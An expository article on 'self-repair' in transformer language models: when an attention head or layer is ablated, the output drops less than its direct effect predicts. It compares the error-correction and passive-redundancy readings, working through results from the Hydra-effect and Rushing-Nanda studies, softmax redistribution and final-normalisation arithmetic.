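# Self-repair after ablation in neural networks: learned error correction or passive redundancy

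## Ablation, self-repair and the two readings

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained neural network to lose less than expected when a researcher switches off one of its parts. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A researcher removes one part's output partway through a run and calculates, from that part's own contribution, how far the score of the right answer should fall. The score falls by less because later steps of the computation also change. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the effect in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, where some parts started doing a task only after the parts that normally did it were removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named it after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

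The Hydra comparison and the word "repair" both suggest that a network detects damage and corrects for it. Some researchers think this is roughly right. Others think the network does neither, and only appears to repair itself because many parts push towards the same answer and some steps in the computation hide the loss of any one part.

### How a transformer builds its answer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would follow the tokens so far. A transformer does this by keeping a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

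Attention heads and MLP layers add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head carries information from one position's stream to another's, so the vector at the end of a sentence can hold a name from its beginning. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates on its input. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a whole layer, a single head or a single neuron. Because components can only add, a later component can't delete an earlier one's output and can only cancel it by adding the opposite vector.

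After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length, and a matrix called the unembedding turns the result into one score per token in the vocabulary. A last step converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

The final vector is a sum of the components' outputs, so a logit is very nearly a sum too. If the number that layer normalization divides by is held at its value from the run, the logit for a given word is the sum of each component's contribution, known as its direct effect, plus a constant. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 on "Mary" has raised the logit for "Mary" by 0.5. Holding the divisor fixed is a simplification that will matter later, because in a real run the divisor depends on the whole residual stream and changes when any component's output does.

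### Three ways to switch a component off

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run and letting the run continue. A transformer has no null value for an absent head, so researchers have to choose a replacement, and they mostly use one of three.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, but zero is not necessarily the component's neutral state, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out. Later components may rely on the component's typical output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this and got noisy results from zero ablation, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays constant. After mean ablation, a head that always outputs some name will still output something name-like, but it will no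 longer favour the particular name in the sentence. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text. This is a value the component really produces, but a single sample can be unrepresentative, so McGrath and colleagues used fifteen alternative prompts to reduce this problem.

An ablation result is always relative to the replacement used, and the choice of replacement can change it substantially. In one test in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the researchers kept only a circuit, the subset of components supposed to carry a prediction, and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3 percent when it was resampled.

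### The gap that defines self-repair

McGrath and colleagues define two effects in terms of interventions. The total effect is the change in the logit when one changes a component's output and lets everything after it recompute, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect is the change in the logit when one makes the same intervention but holds every other component at the value it had in the untouched run, so that the change can reach the output only directly through the residual stream.

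A component can have a direct effect without much indirect effect, or vice versa. An early head that marks a name as a repeat may add nothing directly to any logit but still be indispensable, because later heads use the mark. A head in the last layer has almost nothing after it to influence, so its effect is nearly all direct. If a head has both effects, one would expect ablating it to do more damage than removing the direct effect alone, since ablation may also disrupt later components that depend on the head. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

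Rushing and Nanda turn that discrepancy into a quantity:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token. The researcher replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which will hardly favour that token, so its direct effect drops to about zero, a change of −0.5. The logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing else responded, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes elsewhere offset three fifths of the lost direct effect.

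The meaning of a negative self-repair value depends on the head's original effect. If the head was lowering the correct token's logit, removing it should raise that logit, and compensation gives a negative value. If the head was helping, a negative value means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and leave it out of their study. Self-repair can also exceed the original direct effect, in which case the model scores the correct token higher with the head removed than with it in place.

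The formula is an accounting identity, not a claim about mechanism. Any difference between the two changes counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda split this difference into changes in the direct effects of later attention heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLP layers, and a remainder that they attribute to the final normalisation. The normalisation is a division rather than a component in any interesting sense.

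### Why an ablation score can mislead

Much of this work uses a small task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary", the name that isn't the giver's. Researchers score the model by the difference between the logits of the two names. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues traced the answer mostly to three late attention heads, the name movers, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

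An investigator who did not know this might look for the important heads by deleting candidates. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three name movers shifts the margin by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because other heads compensate. The name movers would therefore seem unimportant, even though they write the answer. The compensating heads would seem unimportant too, since deleting them while the name movers are running has little effect. So the ablation score understates a component's importance whenever others compensate for its loss, and it can understate the importance of the compensating components as well. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, note that attempts to evaluate unlearning (the removal of particular knowledge from a model) rely on the same kind of inference.

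Rushing and Nanda observe that someone mapping a circuit only has to sort components into important and unimportant. Importance is so unevenly spread that even when ablation greatly understates a component's importance, the component will rarely be misclassified. They worry more about borderline components, and about narrow tasks where compensation is close to complete. They also leave open whether to call a head important if it makes a large direct contribution but removing it changes nothing.

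### What "repair" can mean in a network that runs forward once

A transformer produces each prediction in one pass from the first layer to the last. No component receives the final logits, compares them with a target and revises them, and the weights do not change during the pass. McGrath and colleagues rely on this when they locate compensation, because ablating a layer cannot change the output of any layer that is not downstream of it. "Feedback" or "correction" can therefore mean only that a later component reads a residual stream from which something is missing and writes something different as a result.

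That still leaves room for quite different behaviour, as a toy model from the same paper shows. Let a component $x$ copy an input $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later component. At least two choices of $f$ leave $y$ unchanged when $x$ is set to zero. One is $f = -x$, which always cancels $x$, so $y$ is zero before and after the ablation and nothing has replaced $x$. Another is an $f$ that is zero when $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. Here $y$ equals $u$ throughout, and $f$ has replaced $x$ after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives the same value for both, because in both the ablation removes the direct effect of $x$ and leaves the output unchanged.

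The replacing version also requires the network to read $u$ by a separate route, because from $x$ alone it could not distinguish a broken component from an input that happened to be zero. Anyone who claims that a network detects a missing signal must explain how the detector gets information about what the signal should have been.

### Two readings, and two questions inside them

On the error-correction reading, networks have learned mechanisms that detect a missing or wrong signal and make up for it. Wang and colleagues offered an early version. They guessed that GPT-2 small had compensating heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the network's activity and so would have rewarded robustness to parts that fail. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, which rules dropout out as a necessary cause, but they still described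 "actively self-repairing computations" as something beyond redundancy. In the current form of the idea, correction also happens in ordinary runs, without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer proposes features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

On the redundancy reading, compensation comes from parallel contributions, saturating steps (whose output hardly changes once their input is large) and connections that already existed between components, without anything detecting a loss. Ahmad and colleagues state this most clearly, describing self-repair as the "passive release of a pre-existing coupling". Rushing and Nanda moved partly towards this reading. They began by assuming that the models were repairing themselves on purpose, then found that part of the effect, but not all of it, was an arithmetic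 side effect of the normalisation step.

Each reading must explain a fact that favors the other. A model in normal use never has a head deleted, so it is hard to see why training would use capacity to prepare for that, and McGrath and colleagues make the same point about their own finding. Yet in their examples, one later attention layer compensated by raising its contribution while the other attention layers barely changed, which is at least what a dedicated substitute would look like.

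The two readings are harder to decide between than they need to be because each combines a claim about what the compensating part responds to with a claim about whether training shaped it to compensate. Either claim can be true without the other.

Suppose a late head copies a name to the output unless the residual stream already carries a signal that the name has been supplied. In ordinary text that signal is often absent, because the earlier heads miss names in unusual positions, and training has favoured the late head for catching those names. If an earlier head is ablated on an easy sentence, the signal disappears and the late head copies the name. The late head does detect a missing signal, but training shaped it to handle sentences the earlier heads miss, and its usefulness after an ablation is accidental.

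Suppose instead that a network's trainers deleted heads at random throughout training, and the network learned to spread its support for the answer over eight heads in the last layer. Each head writes one unit in the answer's direction. The rest of the stream has length 6 at right angles to that direction, so the whole stream has length 10. If the logit is ten times the answer's component divided by the stream's length, it is 8, and each head's direct effect is 1. Removing one head reduces the answer's component to 7 but also shortens the stream to about 9.2, so the logit falls only to about 7.6. By the formula, about 0.6 of the lost unit came back. Training did arrange this network to survive the loss of a head, but the seven remaining heads do exactly what they did before, and the recovery comes entirely from dividing by a shorter stream length.

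A similar separation has appeared in real models. Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition between neighbouring layers is absent at the start of training and grows during it, which looks like a learned correction. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) also saw the cancelling grow with training. But in the ten models they examined, all of one common design, the next layer's MLP damped the previous layer's output at the same token no more than it damped that layer's output at a different token.

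## How much of an ablated signal comes back

Most published figures for the size of self-repair come from McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024). Their models, which are now old, were Chinchilla, GPT-2, the Pythia models (an open family built for research) and the original Llama-7B. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers while the model completed factual statements, and found compensation that was large and, at some depths, very regular. Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head at a time on ordinary text, and found compensation that was partial and so uneven that they gave no single figure for it.

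### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues took their prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, removing the object from each for the model to fill in. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should lead to "baseball". On each of 1,209 prompts, they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. They first subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

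They ran the unmodified model and recorded the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer. Then they resample-ablated one layer and recorded all the direct effects again. Averaged over the fifteen alternative prompts, the ablated layer's direct effect was about zero, as intended.

Subtracting the clean direct effects from the ablated ones gives the response of each later layer. McGrath and colleagues call the sum of these responses the compensatory effect. For an ablated attention layer $k$ in a model with $L$ layers, it is

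$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{MLP}_l)$$

The MLP sum starts at $k$ because each layer's MLP runs after its attention, so the MLP in layer $k$ can respond to the ablation. The sum leaves out the contribution of the final normalisation, which Rushing and Nanda's formula includes.

In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, one of which removes attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raises its contribution to the top token. Many of the MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and after the ablation they lower it less. McGrath and colleagues called this evidence "largely anecdotal" because they had picked layers with large direct effects, so they then ablated every layer on every prompt. For each layer, they fitted a straight line relating the compensatory effect to the layer's direct effect.

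The variance explained by a fitted line measures how regular the compensation is from prompt to prompt, while the slope measures how much of the loss it makes up. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of a layer's direct effect, the compensation would be perfectly regular but small, with 100 percent of the variance explained and a slope of 0.1.

The linear fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 percent of the variance. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the logit for "baseball" lowers that logit by about 0.6. The slope was below one at every layer after the thirteenth, so compensation there was incomplete.

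The line fits poorly near the beginning and the end of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect, so later layers have little to replace, but removing an early layer does a lot of damage because later layers build on its output. The last layers have direct effects but almost nothing after them that could compensate for their removal.

The kind of response also changes with depth. Later attention layers do considerably more of the compensating after an early ablation than after a late one. By layer 22, the MLP layers' response is a better predictor than the attention layers', and at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from MLP layers that cancel less than they did before the ablation. So the 92 percent comes from a layer where other attention heads growing in importance account for hardly any of the compensation. The Hydra comparison fits ablations earlier in the network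 better.

### Two toy functions with the same total effect

The toy model of McGrath and colleagues, in which $x$ copies $u$ and the output is $y = x + f$, separates these two kinds of response with its two choices of $f$:

$$f_{\text{erasure}}(x,u) = -x \qquad\qquad f_{\text{self-repair}}(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They use "self-repair" here in a narrower sense than Rushing and Nanda. With $u = 1$ the values are:

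| | Erasure | Self-repair (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ in the clean run | −1 | 0 |
| $y$ in the clean run | 0 | 1 |
| $f$ after setting $x$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $y$ after setting $x$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total effect on $y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Compensatory effect (change in $f$) | +1 | +1 |

The total effect is zero in both columns. In the erasure column, $f$ cancels everything $x$ writes, so none of it reaches $y$, and it is reasonable to conclude from the zero that $x$ doesn't matter. The same conclusion would be badly wrong in the other column, where $x$ supplies the whole output in the clean run.

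The compensatory effect is also the same in both columns, but the clean value of $f$ differs, so an investigator has to look at what each later component contributed before the ablation as well as how much it changed. McGrath and colleagues could tell the responses in Chinchilla apart because they had recorded every layer's clean direct effect. The direct effect of a cancelling MLP layer starts out negative and moves towards zero, while attention layer 20 contributes more support than it did before the ablation.

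### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside narrow tasks and when a single attention head is ablated rather than a whole layer. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training data, and resample-ablated each head in turn. For each token, they compared the head's direct effect with the change in the logit of the token that actually came next. They did the same for GPT-2 small and medium and other Pythia models, and used fewer tokens for larger models such as Llama-7B.

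Removing a head often hurt the model's output less than the head's direct effect would predict. This self-repair occurred mostly in the later layers, though it varied widely between heads in the same layer. Even some heads in Pythia-1B's last layer showed it. Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after those heads, and it must account for some of the self-repair.

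Compensation varies a lot between tokens, which the averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads show clear compensation on average, but on a given token it may be close to zero or exceed what the head contributed. For the other two heads, the direct effect barely predicts the effect of removal. One of them, head 14 in layer 20, often has a large direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may be compensating for it almost completely.

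McGrath and colleagues found only a weak link between direct effect and ablation damage at most depths. Rushing and Nanda guessed that removing a whole layer might be too drastic and that smaller ablations might give cleaner results, but the results for single heads were just as messy. Rushing and Nanda's plots immediately rule out simple hypotheses such as 70 percent self-repair for all late heads.

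This is compatible with the 70 percent in Chinchilla, because the studies differ in several ways. The Counterfact prompts share one form and ask for one kind of answer, while The Pile is mixed text. McGrath and colleagues followed the token the model ranked first, while Rushing and Nanda followed the token that actually came next. The model often ranked that token lower, and removing a head that pushed it towards another word can then improve the prediction. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it's hard to say how much of the disorder comes from self-repair and how much from ordinary text.

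### Breakage and the top 2 percent

Rushing and Nanda count a change as repair if the self-repair value has the same sign as the head's direct effect, and as breakage if the signs differ. If removing a head with a direct effect of +0.5 lowers the logit by 0.9, the self-repair value is −0.4, which is breakage. For a head with a direct effect of −0.5, the same value would be repair. By this test, removing an early Chinchilla layer mostly causes breakage, since the damage is large and the direct effect is close to zero.

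The test classifies only the net result of an ablation, so it can miss repair and breakage that happen at the same time. If one later head adds 0.4 and another loses 0.4, the formula gives zero, as it would if nothing had responded. Small changes in both directions seem to be common. Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40 percent of the neurons in a model's last MLP layer shift slightly after an ablation, in ways that largely cancel.

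Their main comparison across models averages each head's self-repair over the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct effect was highest, about 20,000 out of a million. A head contributes little to most predictions and a lot to a few, so an average over all tokens would mostly cover tokens on which the head did almost nothing.

The trouble gets worse when self-repair is expressed as a percentage of the direct effect. For example, if a head's direct effect on one token is 2.0 and the logit falls by 0.8, 60 percent comes back. If the direct effect on another token is 0.01 and the logit rises by 0.09, self-repair is 0.10, or 1,000 percent. The two percentages average 530, although about 65 percent of the lost contribution came back over both tokens together. Rushing and Nanda show that unfiltered averages of this kind produce extreme values in real models. For the one percentage they report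 prominently, a share of around 30 percent for the final normalisation, they filtered the tokens and capped each token's value between 0 and 100. The cap counts an overshoot as complete repair and breakage as no repair. They advise treating the figure as a rough indication.

Filtering also makes breakage easier to recognise. The head's direct effect is positive on nearly all the selected tokens, and when it is positive, a negative self-repair value can only mean breakage. But filtering also changes which cases the average describes. Rushing and Nanda point out that when a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably support it too. Parallel support is therefore likely to be strongest on the selected tokens, which is where the redundancy reading predicts compensation. The averages show that ablating a late head lowers the correct token's logit by less than the head's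 direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They provide little evidence about the remaining 98 percent of tokens, or about cases where a head is the only component supporting the correct token.

### Other yardsticks since 2024

Work from 2026 has mostly used narrower tasks or other measures. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers raises the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. They then removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their outputs from an untouched run. Blocking the response lowered the margin between the two names by 0.57, about half the gain in direct contribution. The two figures can differ because other parts of the network can still respond when the backup heads are held fixed, so even in the best-studied case the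 amount of repair depends on how one measures it.

In *Accordion* (2026), components interact in the opposite direction. The model runs some of its layers more than once, and the experiment removed the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9, first one layer at a time and then all together. The three separate removals raised the model's prediction error by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat (a unit of information) per token, while the joint removal raised it by only 8.07. When components back each other up, removing them together should do more damage than the separate removals combined. Gong and colleagues found this pattern when they removed the name movers together with their backups, which did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added up. The three layers in *Accordion* behave more like links in a chain, where losing one does about as much damage, on average, as losing them all,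 though the paper warns that these measurements alone can't identify a mechanism.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) looked for self-repair outside language, in models that make predictions from tables of data. It skipped, repeated or swapped layers, then compared how well the model predicted immediately after the change with how well it predicted at the final layer. In TabPFN 2.5, one such model, some large drops in prediction quality had nearly vanished by the final layer, but drops caused in the early layers typically remained. This fits the pattern in Chinchilla, where early layers have little direct effect for other layers to replace, and much of the later computation depends on them.

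The way a score combines layers can also exaggerate compensation. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) follows small toy models through training. For each pair of layers, it measures how much the later layer's influence grows after the earlier one is ablated, then reports the largest value over all pairs. This maximum is useful for noticing when compensation first appears, but it can be high because one layer responds strongly, even if the other layers together lose as much influence as that layer gains. McGrath and colleagues' sum would put the compensation in such a model at zero.

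### Locating a response and explaining it

A logit is very nearly a sum of direct effects, so adding up their changes can trace a response to particular components, such as attention layer 20 or the last few MLP layers. But this only finds components that write directly to the answer. Suppose an early head marks a name as a repeat, and another early head supplies the same mark after the first is ablated. The late heads that read the mark behave as before, and the logit doesn't change. The ablated head had no direct effect, so the formula gives 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for a head that never mattered. Rushing and Nanda call the restriction to direct effects a strong limitation of their work. McGrath and colleagues likewise left open whether compensating layers replace the features that an ablated layer would have provided, or only its effect on the logits.

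Applying the unembedding to a component's output is a less reliable way to measure its contribution the further the component is from the end of the network. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why every compensating component found so far is a late one. They instead change a component's activation inside the already disturbed model and record the total change in the output, which includes the component's effects through later layers.

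Even a complete list of what changed would not show why it changed. The toy function that McGrath and colleagues call self-repair tests whether $x$ matches $u$, and its output depends on the result. The function $f = u - x$ has no such test and subtracts $x$ from $u$ whatever the value of $x$. The two functions give the same output at $x = u$ and $x = 0$, the only values $x$ takes in a clean run and under zero ablation, so every direct effect and every total effect is the same. Their outputs differ in between. With $u = 1$ and $x = 0.5$, the function with the test outputs 1 and raises $y$ to 1.5, while $f = u - x$ outputs 0.5 and keeps $y$ at 1.

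Ahmad and colleagues make the same objection to ablation studies generally. A deletion gives only one data point, which is not enough to tell whether a component switches on or responds in proportion to what is missing. McGrath and colleagues had left the matter open in 2023. The questions at the end of their paper include what the compensating heads are "responding to the presence/absence of in the residual stream".

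## Additive voting and saturation as causes of masking

In the simplest version of the redundancy reading, the compensating heads don't need to respond to the ablation. Many components each add some support for the same answer (additive voting), so removing one leaves most of the support in place. This explains why a model often keeps its answer after an ablation, but not self-repair as Rushing and Nanda measure it, because removing a component from a plain sum lowers the total by the full amount that component contributed.

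### What a plain sum predicts

Suppose that several components add to a logit, that each writes the same thing whatever the others do, and that nothing rescales the total. If component $i$ has direct effect $d_i$ and $b$ is a constant, then

$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_i d_i$$

Zero-ablating component $j$ lowers the logit by $d_j$ and also lowers the component's own direct effect by $d_j$. Rushing and Nanda's formula subtracts the second change from the first:

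$$\text{self-repair} = -d_j - (-d_j) = 0$$

Splitting a total among more components makes each contribution smaller, but ablating a component still removes its whole contribution. A total of 5 falls by exactly 0.05 when one of a hundred equal contributors is removed, and by exactly 2.5 when one of two is removed.

Gong and colleagues define the interaction between two components as the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each alone. If the logits are a plain sum of the components' contributions, every interaction is zero, so removing GPT-2 small's name movers together with their backups should damage the logits exactly as much as the separate removals combined. They measured 1.9 times as much damage.

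When several components support the same answer, a model can lose one of them and still give that answer. Suppose five components each add 1 to the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", for a total gap of 5. If these were the only candidates, the model would give "Mary" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 0.993. Removing one component reduces the gap to 4 and the probability to 0.982. The model still answers "Mary", so a researcher who measures only accuracy sees no change, although the gap has fallen by the component's full contribution.

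Additive voting can't fully explain compensation measured in logits. For passive redundancy to explain it, there must also be a step that flattens or rescales the sum, or a later component whose ordinary behaviour is to write something different when its input changes.

### Flattening after the sum

Converting logits into probabilities is one such flattening step. Removing the five components one by one lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.993 to 0.982, 0.953, 0.881, 0.731 and finally 0.5. The first removal lowers it by 0.011 and the last by 0.231. If each component is instead removed separately from the intact model, the five reductions add up to 0.056, while removing all five together lowers the probability by 0.493, nearly nine times as much. Measured only by probability, the components seem unimportant alone but matter a great deal together. Backup components produce the same pattern,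 but in this example no component changed its output.

Whether the first loss looks small also depends on the scale. The probability of the right answer falls by about one percentage point, but the probability of the wrong one more than doubles, from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair in logits, before they are converted to probabilities, so the flattening of the probability curve cannot contribute to their figures. It can make a model look robust in studies that score accuracy or probability.

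Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, name the two kinds of combination involved here and add a third. In an ADDER gate, the receiving component sums what its senders supply. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough. In the third kind, an AND gate, the receiver needs all of its senders. They treat every circuit as a combination of these gates.

The gates respond differently to the two standard interventions. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one sender's output with its output on a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one sender's normal output.

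| Gate with two senders | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The receiver's effect disappears | Nothing happens |
| OR | Nothing happens | The receiver's full effect returns |
| ADDER | The effect falls by that sender's share | The effect rises by that sender's share |

Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they recover ADDER and AND gates but not complete OR gates. Chen and colleagues conclude that search methods that delete connections one at a time find part of an OR gate. Once the search has permanently deleted one path, the other becomes necessary, so the search keeps it. Methods that estimate each connection's importance from a gradient find neither path. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths for different functions that the task requires together.

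A sum followed by a cap behaves like an OR gate. If two senders each supply 1 and the receiver can pass on at most 1, removing either sender leaves the output at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. No component detects the loss. But McGrath and colleagues' toy function, which supplies $u$ only when $x$ fails to match it, also gives an OR gate, because the output survives the loss of either $x$ or the substitute. An OR gate therefore shows that two paths can substitute for each other, but not whether one of them detects the other's absence.

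### Attention weights that redistribute

The softmax function in each attention head is the clearest source of OR-like behaviour inside the network. At each position, the head scores every token it can read from. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to get weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information it would copy from each token.

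Suppose an attention head gives two of ten tokens, say two mentions of "Mary", a score of 5 and the other eight a score of 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the two mentions share 297/305, or 0.974, of the attention. If an ablation earlier in the network drops one mention's score to 0, the weight on the other rises from 0.487 to 148/157, or 0.943. If both mentions carry the same information, the head copies nearly as much of it as before. Without the redistribution, it would have lost about half.

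If both scores drop to 0, all ten tokens get a weight of 0.1, so the two mentions together get only 0.2. The head loses about 0.025 of the information when either score drops alone (the mention with the lowered score keeps a weight of 0.006) and 0.774 when both drop.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this "attention self-repair". They compare it to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would kill him. Stopping one soldier would not save the prisoner, so someone who tested one soldier at a time would conclude that neither caused the death.

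They also showed that gradients miss the effect. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, let $a_j$ be its score, and let $g_j$ be the rate at which the output logit $z$ changes with that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k \,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one token's score takes weight away from the others. If all the tokens contribute equally to the answer, $g_j - g_k$ is zero and the gain cancels the loss. In the ten-token example, the derivative of the amount of information copied is 1 with respect to either mention's weight, but only 0.013 with respect to either mention's score.

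To see how often this happens, Edin and colleagues took the most influential 1 percent of attention weights and kept the cases where at least two tokens held more than 0.01 of the weight and contributed almost equally to the answer. They found such cases in every input, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, on fact-checking prompts, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. They selected these cases using the condition under which the arithmetic predicts masking, and they say they set the thresholds only to get a countable set. The counts therefore show that the condition is common, but not how much of a typical component's influence the softmax hides.

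Saturated attention can also cause errors in attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output with its value on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that the method missed many important queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores. Suppose one token has a score of 10 and nine have a score of 0, so the first token gets 0.9996 of the attention. The softmax is so flat there that the gradient predicts the weight will fall by only 0.004 if the score drops to 0, when it actually falls to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues fixed most of these errors in one test on Pythia-12B by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

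When one token dominates, an ordinary ablation gives the right answer and only the shortcut fails. But if two tokens are interchangeable, the ablation also understates how much either score matters, and recomputing the softmax exactly would not fix this. Edin and colleagues instead flatten the softmax when they compute gradients, which approximates the effect of several scores dropping together. They acknowledge that this isn't always the right effect to estimate. If the change a researcher cares about would lower only one of the scores, the small effect that ablation measures is correct.

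Rushing and Nanda's formula mostly does not capture attention self-repair, because this kind of self-repair typically hides the importance of an earlier component that raises a token's score in a later head and has almost no direct effect of its own. The softmax can make such a component look unimportant without adding to the measured self-repair, and it can also limit the damage from removing the component.

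Redistribution could raise the figure in one way. Suppose a late head splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", with a score of 5 each and eight other tokens at 0. If ablating an earlier head reduced the score on "John" to 0, the weight on "Mary" would rise from 0.487 to 0.943, and the late head would add almost twice as much support for "Mary". This would count as self-repair if the ablated head had also been supporting "Mary" directly. A researcher might describe the late head as taking over, though it has only applied the same softmax to different scores.

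### The final normalisation

Let $S$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. If an ablation shortens the stream, $S$ falls to some smaller value $S'$, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows by the ratio $S/S'$. Rushing and Nanda worked out the result for a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel, where no other component can respond:

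$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The self-repair is therefore 0.29, or 58 percent of the lost contribution, even though no component has changed its output.

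Subtracting the head's own change from both sides gives a simpler expression:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right)$$

The bracket on the right is the logit that is left once the head's contribution has gone. It hardly depends on how large that contribution was, so the same shortening of the stream restores nearly the same amount after a small loss as after a large one:

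| Head's direct effect | Change in the logit | Self-repair | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.20 | 0.30 | 298% |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 2.0 | −1.74 | 0.26 | 13% |

In the first row, the correct token has a higher logit after the ablation than before it. This might explain some of the overshoots in Rushing and Nanda's plots of individual tokens. The increase also means that normalisation alone would not produce the same rate of repair for every head, such as 70 percent, unless ablating heads with larger direct effects also shortened the stream proportionally more.

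The rescaling applies to every token's logit, so the correct token gains less on its rivals than the table suggests. Suppose the runner-up has a logit of 10. After the ablation and the rescaling, the correct token is at 14.79 and the runner-up at 10.2, a gap of 4.59. Without the rescaling, the gap would have been 4.5. Normalisation therefore adds 0.29 to the correct token's logit but only 0.09 to its lead. Rushing and Nanda make the same calculation for two tokens 10 logits apart and find that the gap grows by 0.2, which they regard as a nontrivial fraction of a typical head's direct effect. This source of apparent repair should be considerably weaker on tasks scored by the logit difference between two names, such as the indirect object task, than in studies that follow one token's logit.

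### Why removing a head shortens the stream

Removing a vector from a sum doesn't always make the sum much shorter. If a residual stream of length 100 includes a head's output of length 10 at right angles to the rest, removing that output leaves a stream of length 99.5, which normalization scales up by a factor of only 1.005. Replacing the output with another of length 10, also at right angles to the rest, returns the length to 100, so the normalization factor doesn't change.

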